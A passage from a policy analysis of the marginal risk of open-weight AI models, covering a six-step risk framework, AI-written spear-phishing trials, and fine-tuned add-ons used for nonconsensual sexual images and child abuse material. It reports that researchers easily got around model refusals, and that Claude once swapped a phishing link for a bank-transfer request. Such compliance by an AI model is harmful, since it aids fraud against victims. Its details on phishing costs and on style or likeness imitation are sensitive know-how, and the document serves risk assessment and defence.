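Kapoor and colleagues conclude from an incomplete score only that the study does not, on its own, show that open models add to the risk. The study may still be right, and the misuse it describes may still be harmful. They did not require studies to include a comparison with closed models or older technology, so some of the studies they chose never set out to show added risk. They also picked only one study for each kind of misuse, so the six-out-of-seven result cannot be used to estimate what share of all research has the same gaps.

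The score reflects how much of the six-step framework a study covers, so researchers could earn a complete score and still conclude that a release adds no risk.

In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

### Two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues also did two preliminary analyses of their own, with very different results. In the first, from February 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

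Attackers already had good tools for finding software flaws and breaking into systems. Fuzzers find flaws by feeding software many unusual inputs until something breaks, and the free toolkit Metasploit helps people test whether they can break into a system. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly did so, but it was unclear whether these ran on open models.

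Closed models did not seem to hinder attackers much either. Kapoor and colleagues showed the same flawed code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open model, and asked what was wrong with it, and both found the flaw. A programmer checking their own work would ask the same question, so the company behind a closed model cannot easily tell which users are attackers.

Defenders could use the same ability. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer, and companies can find and fix flaws in their own software before others find them. Kapoor and colleagues said their judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically as models improved. The hacking ability of open models in 2026 has made the 2024 judgment out of date, and any revision should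 start with these assumptions.

In the second case, digitally altered sexual images of people who had not consented to them, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk. People had already made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with simpler technology than today's models. But with an open image model, someone could fine-tune a version to depict a specific person and share it, and other people could then make new images of that person with little skill. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real incidents.

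Whether a model was open or closed mattered in this case, because developers of closed services could block sexual images of real people, while users of open models easily got around such restrictions. New defenses also looked difficult, because many image models could run on a laptop or even a phone, so it was too late to stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more feasible to act against people who distribute the images or the models tailored to make them, although private and encrypted channels would limit the effect.

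Both kinds of misuse existed before open models, so the existing risk alone does not explain the different verdicts. They differ largely because of whether the people at risk can use the technology to protect themselves. A software company can use a model to find flaws in its own code, but having an image generator does not protect a woman whose photographs somebody has used. She depends on platforms, police and legislators to act for her.

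### Limits of the framework

Kapoor and colleagues note that the framework does not weigh added risks against added benefits or count what people would lose if a developer decided not to release a model, so it cannot settle whether a release is a good idea. Suppose the release in the invented example also saved small businesses $200,000 in translation costs. The added fraud would still be $24,000, and somebody would have to decide whether the saving justified it, even though the fraud victims might not be the people who saved the money.

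The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights for the White House, dealt with part of this problem by defining marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks. It counts only the benefits and risks that open weights add beyond those of closed models and other technology. But this doesn't provide a way to weigh the benefits against the risks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* expects different organizations to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending partly on how much risk they will tolerate.

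The framework also covers only threats that someone has already thought of. An analyst who adds up expected harm over a list of known kinds of misuse implicitly treats the harm from any unlisted kind as zero. This gap is serious for the most capable models, since people may discover new uses for them only after release, and following the six steps more carefully would not close it.

The third limit is coordination. The framework can show that a defense would work if several organizations acted together, but it gives them no incentive to do so. For example, the developers of open image models would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share customized models, to reduce sexual images made without consent. Each might prefer to leave the work to the others. An analyst who counts such a defense in the fifth step should consider whether anyone is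 likely to build it.

The framework also doesn't specify how much added risk is too much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators must set a tolerable level of risk before they can use marginal risk, because small increases from successive releases can add up.

### The burden of proof

Critics of this approach worry that it requires people who warn of a danger to prove it, while developers go on releasing models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a general version of this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They object less to measuring marginal risk than to waiting for the measurements before regulating. One of their examples is an argument by Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI.

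Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that estimates of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so a government that followed this advice strictly might never act. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed because researchers study what is easy to measure, companies choose what to disclose, and unprecedented disasters produce no data before they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence, which helped delay regulation for years.

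Open weights make the problem worse in one respect, because outsiders usually cannot study a model's weights until the developer has published them. NTIA warned that the evidence needed to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, when nobody can take the copies back. If critics have to supply the proof, they will often have it too late for it to be useful.

Parts of Kapoor and colleagues' paper support this reading. They scored studies that warned about misuse but did not apply the same test to any claims that open models are safe. They also recommended that policymakers consider further measures only if the marginal risks proved significant after researchers had reduced the uncertainty. The paper's 25 authors include employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies that develop or host open models, although most of the others work at universities and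 nonprofits.

The six steps don't assign the burden of proof to anyone. A developer who claims that its release adds little risk needs the same baseline as a critic who claims that it adds a lot. Developers can make this comparison before release, as OpenAI did in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which compares one of its models with those already available. Kapoor and colleagues caution that evidence of a small marginal risk today does not prove that the risk will stay small. NTIA, which adopted the marginal approach, rejects the idea that it is wise to release an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

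This reply defends the framework successfully, but it doesn't settle what to do when evidence is missing, as it usually is. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, would reverse the burden of proof by opening a model only when there is credible evidence that people can effectively mitigate its risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the more modest demand that developers evaluate the risks before any release.

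A strict reversal has the opposite weakness, because it could block almost any release, along with its benefits. Nobody can show that a model is safe against threats nobody has thought of. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against making precaution the default for this kind of uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues raise the related concern that some proposed duties, such as responsibility for everything users later do with a model, are nearly impossible for an open developer to fulfill.

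Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because duties to assess risks, document them and report incidents produce the missing evidence, usually at a much lower cost than substantive rules.

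By that reasoning, a government would not need proof of marginal risk to require developers to work through something like the six steps and publish the result. It would need considerably more evidence to ban a release. This division seems fair, since developers have the model and can test it while they can still hold it back. The requirement would add some paperwork and delay, which would burden a small laboratory more than a large company.

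## Phishing tailored with private data

Phishing is an attempt to trick people into clicking a harmful link, giving up a password or sending money. Most phishing emails are sent in identical form to thousands of people. In spear phishing, the fraudster writes to one person, using facts about them. Finding those facts takes time, so fraudsters used to save spear phishing for people with a lot of money or access.

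Language models can now research targets and write phishing emails for a few cents, and several trials have shown that people click on the links. These trials are weaker evidence about open weights, because most used closed models, and the one that used a fine-tuned open model to tailor emails did not compare it with an untuned version.

### What private data adds to a message

A stolen mailbox can improve a fraudulent email in four ways. It contains facts, such as the name of a project or the amount of an unpaid invoice. It reveals relationships, including who approves payments and whose requests nobody questions. It helps with timing, because a fraudster who knows that a deposit is due on Friday can write on Thursday. It also holds hundreds of samples of how particular people write.

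A prompt can supply the first three more cheaply and accurately than training can. Fine-tuning is mainly useful for the fourth, style.

Much of the information used to tailor phishing messages is public. Many employers publish job titles, organization charts and news about coming events, and people describe their own work online. Private data adds whatever a mailbox reveals beyond that.

### Trials with closed models

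One of the first demonstrations came from Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*. Hazell used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write individual emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages, at a cost of a fraction of a cent each. Hazell also tried an open model, a chat version of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion weights. Some of its emails looked about as good as GPT-3.5's, but others had nothing to do with the recipient. Hazell sent none of the emails, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would fall for them.

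For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent AI-written phishing emails to human participants. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. Both are closed models, and the team did not attempt fine-tuning. The searches produced accurate and useful profiles for 88% of the people and described the wrong person in 4% of cases.

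Each participant received one of four kinds of email. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates, so it describes models from 2024 despite its date.

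With about 25 people in each group, the higher rates have a margin of error of around 20 percentage points either way. The experts wrote one invitation to join a research project and sent it to everyone in their group, while the program wrote each person a separate email about their own work. Individual tailoring therefore did no better than one well-chosen topic, at least among university people who had just signed up for a study.

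*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, a post on Schneier on Security, the blog of one of the researchers, reports results from an earlier trial with 112 people. GPT-4's emails got clicks from 37% of recipients, and emails written by experts got clicks from 74%. In the later trial both rates were 54%, so more than half of the gap closed because the human emails did worse. The two trials used different participants and messages, so comparing them is a poor measure of progress in AI.

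*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial on 9,129 employees of a public university. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organization, usually from an account the attacker has taken over. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails: one from the recipient's supervisor about professional development, one offering glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and one with a job offer from an unknown colleague. Each employee received one of the six.

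| Email | Author | Clicked the link | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | Professional | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Supervisor's request | GPT-4 | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | Professional | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Eclipse glasses | GPT-4 | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | Professional | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Job offer | GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0.9% |

GPT-4 did significantly better on the eclipse email, and the other differences in clicks and data entry were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in urgency and degree of personalization, which biases the comparison slightly towards a tie. Each row also depends on a single email, which may have been unusually good or bad.

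The scenario mattered far more than the email's author. Employees clicked on the supervisor's request more than four times as often as on the job offer. The topic may explain some of this difference, but so may the sender's internal address. Only 34 of the 463 people who entered data answered a questionnaire, but they agreed strongly, with an average of 4.77 out of 5, that the address had influenced them.

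GPT-4 used no private data for these emails. The university's public directory shows who supervises whom, and recipients trusted the emails because of the address they came from. An attacker gets that address by taking over an account, and a better model would not remove the need to do so.

### A trial with a fine-tuned open model

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing what a fraudster could do with open weights. The researchers ran their trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. For the tailored emails, they used only open models on their own hardware, and Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, wrote the emails.

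They had fine-tuned it with LoRA because small open models often produced badly structured emails. The training examples were fictitious profiles and matching emails written by GPT-4o, so the model learned the form of the task but nothing about the university's staff. Facts about each recipient came from a web search and went into the prompt.

About 10% of the people who received a tailored email clicked on it. Two generic emails, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, each had a click rate of about 4%. Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate. However, most people in the generic groups had no public information online, so they could not have received a tailored email, and they may differ in other ways from the coworkers who did.

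The trial also included a fairer comparison, limited to employees with public information about them. Of the 547 who received a generic email, 32 (5.9%) clicked on it, compared with 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) for tailored emails. By this measure, tailoring raised the click rate by a little over three-quarters. Personal facts may not explain all of that increase, since the generic emails were about a password reset and a staff survey, while many of the tailored ones were invitations to conferences and collaborations.

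A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each target did better than the models. Of the 99 people who received the researcher's emails, 24 clicked. The true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the models' 10%. Czybik and colleagues think stronger models would narrow this gap, and in a small side test ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models did.

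The trial can't show what fine-tuning contributed, because nobody received an email from the untuned Phi-4. In an earlier blind comparison, ten volunteers rated samples from several models, and the researchers chose the fine-tuned Phi-4 based on those ratings. The ratings are a reason to think the training helped, but they don't measure whether the emails would deceive the people who received them.

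Two other recent trials were larger but did not tailor emails to individuals. Czybik and colleagues report that Marie Weinz's team tested emails written by language models on 36,699 people in 2025 and saw click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies. For a 2025 master's thesis, Nathan Sniegowski tested fine-tuned models in a trial with 23,743 people and found that the models' emails often seemed more credible.

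### More detail is not always better

The employees about whom Czybik and colleagues found the most information were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Their click rate was 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for employees with short profiles and 12.1% for those with medium-length profiles. The first group clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did, so general wariness is probably not the main reason.

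The researchers suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles until the personal details faded, but their measurements support this only weakly. The median email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one, a very small difference to explain half as many clicks.

Private data should at least be more accurate than web search results. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to private data, because participants supplied the details themselves. The 180 American workers gave their job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person. Two mentioned only the workplace, and the others used progressively more detail.

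Each step up in detail raised the average convincingness rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%. Over three steps, the odds roughly double. Hypothetically, if 20% of people would open the link in the least tailored email, about 34% would open it in the most tailored one. Participants only stated what they would do, in a survey that told them the emails were simulated phishing, so actual click rates could be quite different.

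Details made an email more believable when they matched the participant's job and routine. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious, and so did a request that would normally arrive some other way. Emails from a named person who mentioned the coworker did better than emails from a department, but GPT-4o chose the senders, so this was not a controlled comparison. Access to a target's mailbox would help a fraudster most with matching the target's job and routine, because it shows what a normal request looks like.

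None of these trials sent people emails based on their own private correspondence, and an ethics board would be unlikely to allow it. Even *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which used only public social media posts, had people rate how suspicious the emails seemed, because measuring how well the emails worked on their intended targets was considered too ethically fraught. The effect of stolen mail on click rates therefore has to be inferred from surveys and from trials with public data.

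### Imitating a known writer

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the fraudster pretends to be someone the victim knows. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this kind of written impersonation, compared with fake voices and videos. Its main evidence is *Panza* (2024), in which Nicolicioiu and colleagues fine-tuned open models on people's emails to make a private writing assistant.

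About 75 emails were enough to imitate a person's writing reasonably well. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on that many, scored about as well as one trained on hundreds on similarity to the wording of the person's real emails. A second measure, which compares the overall distribution of real and generated text, quickly reached about 85% of its maximum as the number of training emails grew, then improved more slowly. Human judges accepted more than half of the emails from models trained on 75 samples as genuine, although the judges had reason to be suspicious.

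Fine-tuning worked better than putting samples of someone's writing into the prompt, even when the prompted model was stronger. The training took a few hours on a graphics card that cost about $1,200. Iofinova and colleagues point out that criminals can also use data that researchers cannot, such as the private correspondence hackers released after breaking into Sony Pictures. They expect attackers to combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model to imitate the supposed sender's style and putting facts about the victim in the prompt.

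This is the best evidence that fine-tuning helps with phishing, but the judges were deciding whether a text was genuine, not whether to send money. Newer models may also be better at copying a style from samples in a prompt, which would reduce the advantage of fine-tuning.

Style also matters only if the victim knows how the supposed sender writes. An email from a bank or an unknown recruiter has no personal style to match. In Bethany and colleagues' trial, a fifth of the people who received a supervisor's request clicked, even though the text did not imitate any particular supervisor. Imitation would probably help most in a longer exchange, or when an unusual request makes the victim look more closely. These studies don't report click rates for either situation.

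### What cheap tailoring changes

Tailoring an email pays when the expected takings exceed the cost:

success rate × money from one victim > cost of one tailored email

An attempt succeeds if the recipient loses money, which is rarer than a click. If 2% of attempts succeed, tailoring that costs $20 per recipient is profitable only if a victim yields more than $1,000 on average ($20 ÷ 0.02). If tailoring costs $0.05, that threshold falls to $2.50.

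The numbers are invented, but the costs are close to real ones. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, or about $19 at the average American wage they used. Their automated system cost about five cents per email.

Hazell explained that because wealth and power are concentrated in a few people, a fraudster who pays for each attempt targets them. When the cost per person falls, tailored emails to people with much less to lose also become worthwhile.

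In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, a successful fraud would cost 100 residents $5,000 each, 900 residents $500 each, and the other 9,000 $50 each. If tailoring an email costs $20, fraudsters do it only for the richest 100. They send everyone else bulk phishing emails, which cost almost nothing and succeed an assumed 1% of the time. If the cost of tailoring falls to $0.05, tailoring emails to every resident becomes worthwhile.

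| Invented example | Expected losses at $20 per tailored email | Expected losses at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who would lose $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 900 people who would lose $500 | $4,500 | $9,000 |
| 9,000 people who would lose $50 | $4,500 | $9,000 |
| Whole town | $19,000 | $28,000 |

Cheap tailoring adds $9,000, all of it from people who were not previously worth the effort. Ignoring bulk phishing would double the estimated increase to $18,000. The expected number of victims rises from 101 to 200.

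Heiding and colleagues estimate that building their system took 260 hours, worth about $16,000. They calculate that a fraudster would have to target about 10,000 people to break even, assuming average takings of $136 per victim and low foreign wages. The figure falls to about 2,900 or rises to 54,000 depending on what share of clicks lead to a payment. They had no credible data on that share, so they borrowed rates from legitimate marketing. They also left out the work of turning a click into money, and note that this makes their profit estimates too high. Their widely quoted finding that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on these assumptions.

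### How much of the saving comes from fine-tuning

Almost none of the fall in cost per email from $20 to $0.05 is due to fine-tuning. Hazell and Heiding et al. both got their low costs by prompting closed models. Czybik et al. paid slightly less, about $0.03 per email, but at a 2% success rate that only lowers the amount each successful fraud must bring in to break even from $2.50 to $1.50. Few victims would yield an amount between those two figures, so the lower cost makes hardly anyone else profitable to target.

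Fine-tuning helped Czybik and colleagues use a small model for a job that small models had done badly. They chose local models because they assumed an attacker would not want a company such as OpenAI to see the work. The attacker in their scenario accepts worse emails in exchange for this secrecy. As open models improve, attackers will give up less quality to keep their work secret, and those with a capable open model may not need to fine-tune it.

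The value of secrecy depends on how much closed providers would otherwise prevent. Refusals alone prevent little, since Heiding and colleagues easily got around them in most models they tried. Iofinova and colleagues asked several closed and open chatbots for potentially harmful emails, and many complied. In one case Claude identified the request as phishing and removed a suspicious link, but replaced it with a request for a bank transfer.

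Monitoring may prevent more, since an account that researches 5,000 strangers and writes to each of them looks suspicious even if every email is polite. The provider can close the account, although the fraudster may open another.

### Hazell's study and the six steps

When Kapoor and colleagues scored earlier studies against their six steps, they used Hazell's paper as their example for phishing. They found that the paper identified the threat, partly covered the existing risk and the ease of defense, and did not cover existing defenses, marginal risk, or uncertainty and assumptions.

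These gaps come largely from the study's design. Hazell did not send the emails, so the study did not test them against spam filters or cautious readers. A convincing email does not by itself show that more attacks will succeed. Hazell also compared the models mainly with one another. To show marginal risk, the study would have needed to compare models with human fraudsters, and open models with closed ones. Most of its emails came from closed models, which would exist whether or not anyone released open weights.

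Later trials have supplied the human comparison, but the comparison between open and closed models is still missing. Applying the six steps to phishing also requires separating two threats. In one, a fraudster with a list of addresses uses public information to tailor emails, as in the trial by Czybik and colleagues. In the other, a fraudster has somebody's mailbox and impersonates its owner to people who know them. Fine-tuning matters mainly for impersonation, but the click trials mostly tested emails tailored from public information.

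### What is known about criminals' use of models

Phishing was common before language models could write it. The FBI's complaint center received about 115,000 phishing reports in 2019, before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, and about 300,000 in 2023, according to figures that Heiding and colleagues cite. Francia and colleagues note that the highest median losses come from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. This fraud depends on knowing who pays whom, so private data is especially useful for it.

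Criminals who had private data have often ignored it. Bethany and colleagues summarize a study in which Grant Ho and colleagues analyzed 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations. Most attackers who had taken over an account sent generic messages from it, although they may have had access to the owner's correspondence. Many of these attacks succeeded.

This research predates modern language models. Cheap models will make tailoring common if fraudsters avoided it because it took too long. But sending from a trusted address may have been enough to fool victims, in which case many fraudsters still won't tailor their messages.

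Security teams have blamed some of the recent growth in phishing on AI, but with little direct evidence. The security company Darktrace, which Hazell cites, reported a 135% rise in novel social engineering attacks on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to chatbots such as ChatGPT. This compares only two months, and a rise in novel attacks does not show how the attackers wrote them. Bethany and colleagues studied a university where phishing incidents rose from 1,947 in 2022 to 2,245 in 2023, but language models were again only a suspected cause. Their paper also cites an industry report that attacks had grown in volume since ChatGPT's release but had not changed in type.

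None of these figures separates fine-tuned models from prompted ones, or open models from closed ones. An investigator usually cannot tell from an email which model wrote it. Providers of closed models can search their own records for fraud, so published cases probably overrepresent those models.

### Filtering and sender authentication

Spam filters work well against bulk phishing. At the university in the lateral phishing trial, automatic systems caught 18,693 attempts in 60 days, while another 934, about 5% of the total, got through and led to incidents. Bulk phishing repeats the same messages and links, so when one recipient reports one, filters can block it for everyone else.

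Individually written emails remove much of that repetition. Czybik and colleagues exempted their emails from the university's filter during the trial, but they also tested how the commercial filter would have treated them, and it flagged one of 3,949. They think the handwritten emails would be just as hard to detect from their language, so models have no special advantage over a skilled fraudster in getting past the filter, but they can get more emails through because they produce more. The researchers also note that a filter could have caught their campaign by its reused sender names.

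Language models may also become better phishing filters. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, and it flagged 97% of the phishing with no false alarms. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to establish that the false alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. The university in the lateral phishing trial delivered 30 million emails in 90 days, so even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have wrongly flagged about 30,000 of them.

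With sender authentication, an organization publishes records that let a receiving server check whether an email came from the domain in its address. A forged address fails this check however convincing the text is. But a fraudster can pass it by registering a similar-looking domain or sending from a hijacked account. A hijacked account is also where a fraudster is most likely to find samples of the owner's writing, so authentication is weakest where fine-tuning on private mail helps most.

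### Payment checks and containment

Companies can protect payments without relying on employees to spot fake emails. An employee who receives new bank details can call the supplier on a number already on file, and a firm can require a second person to approve large transfers. Even a perfect imitation of the chief executive's style fails if somebody calls the chief executive to check. These checks take time, and they fail if employees skip them when a request seems urgent, so a firm has to apply them every time, even when a request looks routine.

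Other measures limit the damage after someone clicks. Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second proof of identity at login, giving each account access only to what its owner needs, and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the authors work, advises organizations to assume that personalized phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

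Training is less dependable. Czybik and colleagues cite some studies that found it effective and others that found little benefit. Their own participants received a warning and training materials shortly before the trial, but a tenth of those who got tailored emails still clicked.

Employees can also protect one another by reporting suspicious emails. Bethany and colleagues describe a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 people at one company, in which Daniele Lain and colleagues found that employees could collectively detect phishing. Tailoring may weaken this defense because a report of one unique email gives less information about the next, and because people may report fewer of them. Francia and colleagues found that as emails included more personal detail, participants who did not intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them.

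### Estimating what open weights add

For emails tailored from public information, the main unknown is how much fraud closed providers prevent. Suppose fraudsters would cause $100 million in losses if no provider tried to stop them, and closed providers' monitoring prevents 10% of those losses. If an open model of equal quality becomes available and every blocked fraudster switches to it, the release adds $10 million in losses, or $60 million if monitoring had been preventing 60%. None of the trials measures this percentage, and providers are in the best position to estimate it from the accounts they close.

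Testing impersonation from a stolen mailbox requires a different experiment. Researchers would have to send people emails that appear to come from someone they know, some written by a fine-tuned model and others by a strong model with the same correspondence in its prompt. Such a trial might be ethically possible if volunteers agreed to share their mail and to receive deceptive messages without notice. Until someone runs one, the case that fine-tuning makes phishing more harmful depends mostly on how well a small model can copy a person's style from 75 emails.

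## Sexual images of real people made with fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can teach a model what a particular person looks like, which helps someone who wants sexual images of that person without their consent. It helps far more with this than with phishing, where it may help somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. Most of the people targeted with such images are women and girls. When the person shown is a child, the images are child sexual abuse material.

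### What a small add-on contributes

An image model learns what bodies, rooms and lighting look like from a vast number of pictures. It can generate a realistic person, but usually not a particular private individual, because its training data contains few or no pictures of her. Fine-tuning on her photographs only has to add her likeness. The model can then place her in any scene it could already generate, including sexual ones if the base model can produce them. The resulting add-on file can be small because one person's appearance adds very little to what the model has already learned.

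A model also learns a likeness from a few photographs much better than it learns facts from a mailbox, because every photograph shows the same face. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found descriptions of add-ons trained on as few as 20 pictures, and a tutorial that advertised training in 15 minutes on a consumer computer. They did not test these claims. Many people have 20 photographs of themselves online, so someone training an add-on often wouldn't need to steal any.

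Training an add-on takes some skill, but using one mostly requires typing a description. On the model-sharing site Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded the add-ons and other model variants that Hawkins and colleagues classified as depicting real people. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of more than 5,000 downloads per uploader.

### Photo editing, face swaps and the Telegram bot

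People made fake sexual images long before this, so the added harm depends on what the older tools could not do.

| Tool | What the user needs | What it produces | Who can stop its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editing | Skill and time for each image | One altered picture | Nobody, if done at home |
| Face-swapping software | A picture or video to put the face into | An existing scene with a new face | Nobody, if run at home |
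| The 2020 Telegram bot | One photograph | An undressed version of that photograph | The bot's operator or Telegram |
| A shared add-on | A way to run the base model | Any number of new scenes | Nobody, once the user has the files |

The Telegram bot had already let people make fake nudes without any skill. For someone who wants only one, an add-on offers fairly little beyond the bot, mainly more realism. Add-ons make a bigger difference by letting someone generate unlimited new scenes of the same person on a private computer, where there is no operator to shut down.

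### Counts of models that depict real people

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute made the most thorough count, collecting the records of every model variant that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. They found 34,439 variants, 80% of which were LoRA add-ons. The hundred most popular accounted for just under a tenth of the downloads, so demand went well beyond a few film stars. More than 1,000 variants had tags connecting their subjects to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers.

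This count measures how many tools were publicly available, not how many sexual images people made with them. A user may download a file and never open it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they relied on tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the variants "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags, so the true share intended for sexual images is probably higher. The count also excludes anything shared privately.

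In a second part of the study, the researchers hand-labeled 15,349 variants of two families of open models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. By December 2024, four months after Flux came out, 44% of Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. These figures cover only variants with a minimum number of downloads. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers more than 40 million images and models on Civitai and also reports a disproportionate rise in sexual content and in deepfakes of women.

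Civitai later banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Hawkins and colleagues had found about 200 there half a year earlier, although in a narrower search.

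Some of these tools were still easy to find in June 2026. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user with more than a dozen add-ons for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The file names showed that the add-ons were made for a base model used mainly for pornography, so their purpose is much clearer than that of a file tagged "Celebrity". But the reporters were looking for examples, and their findings cannot show how common such files are or whether anyone used them.

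### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine child sexual abuse material, publishes the best-known counts of such material made with AI. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

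The monthly rate of still images in early 2026 was 180% higher than in 2025 but only about 80% higher than in 2024, because the number of stills fell in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 totals in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* imply about 7,000 still images in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in 2025, and analysts had the impression that offenders were switching from stills to video as open video models appeared.

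These figures count images the charity found rather than children, and they depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* cautions that some creators produce large sets of images of the same child. The totals also do not show which images came from fine-tuned models, or even from open models.

The charity's observations of offenders are better evidence on that point. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark web forum that offered 202 models in December 2025, some trained to depict identified abuse victims and child actors. Analysts have also found free add-ons trained on images of a survivor who is now in her twenties and cannot stop people from making new images of abuse that never took place.

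According to the IWF, offenders who make this material still prefer open models. Users of some dark web forums warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the companies might keep records that identify them, and some forums ban people who try these services. This is unusually direct evidence of marginal risk, since offenders are comparing the alternatives and choosing models they can run privately. However, it comes from communities that care a lot about anonymity, and other people who make sexual images may be less careful.

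### Ready-made apps and closed services

No source reliably shows how much of the harm comes from open models, closed services and ready-made apps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that these harms are well documented but has only limited data on how common or severe they are.

Apps matter most where the people involved have little technical skill, as in schools. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Investigators identified 11 boys who had made or passed on the images. Ordinary app stores also offer tools that can do this. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) summarizes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps and could have made deepfake nudes with 109 of them.

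Newer image editors can produce a single sexual picture of someone without being trained on the victim's photographs, because the user supplies a photograph with the request. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes a test by AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates technology platforms. The testers gave nine popular image editors on Hugging Face a picture of an AI-generated woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one. An add-on is probably still better for a long series of images with a consistent likeness, but that advantage will shrink as editors improve.

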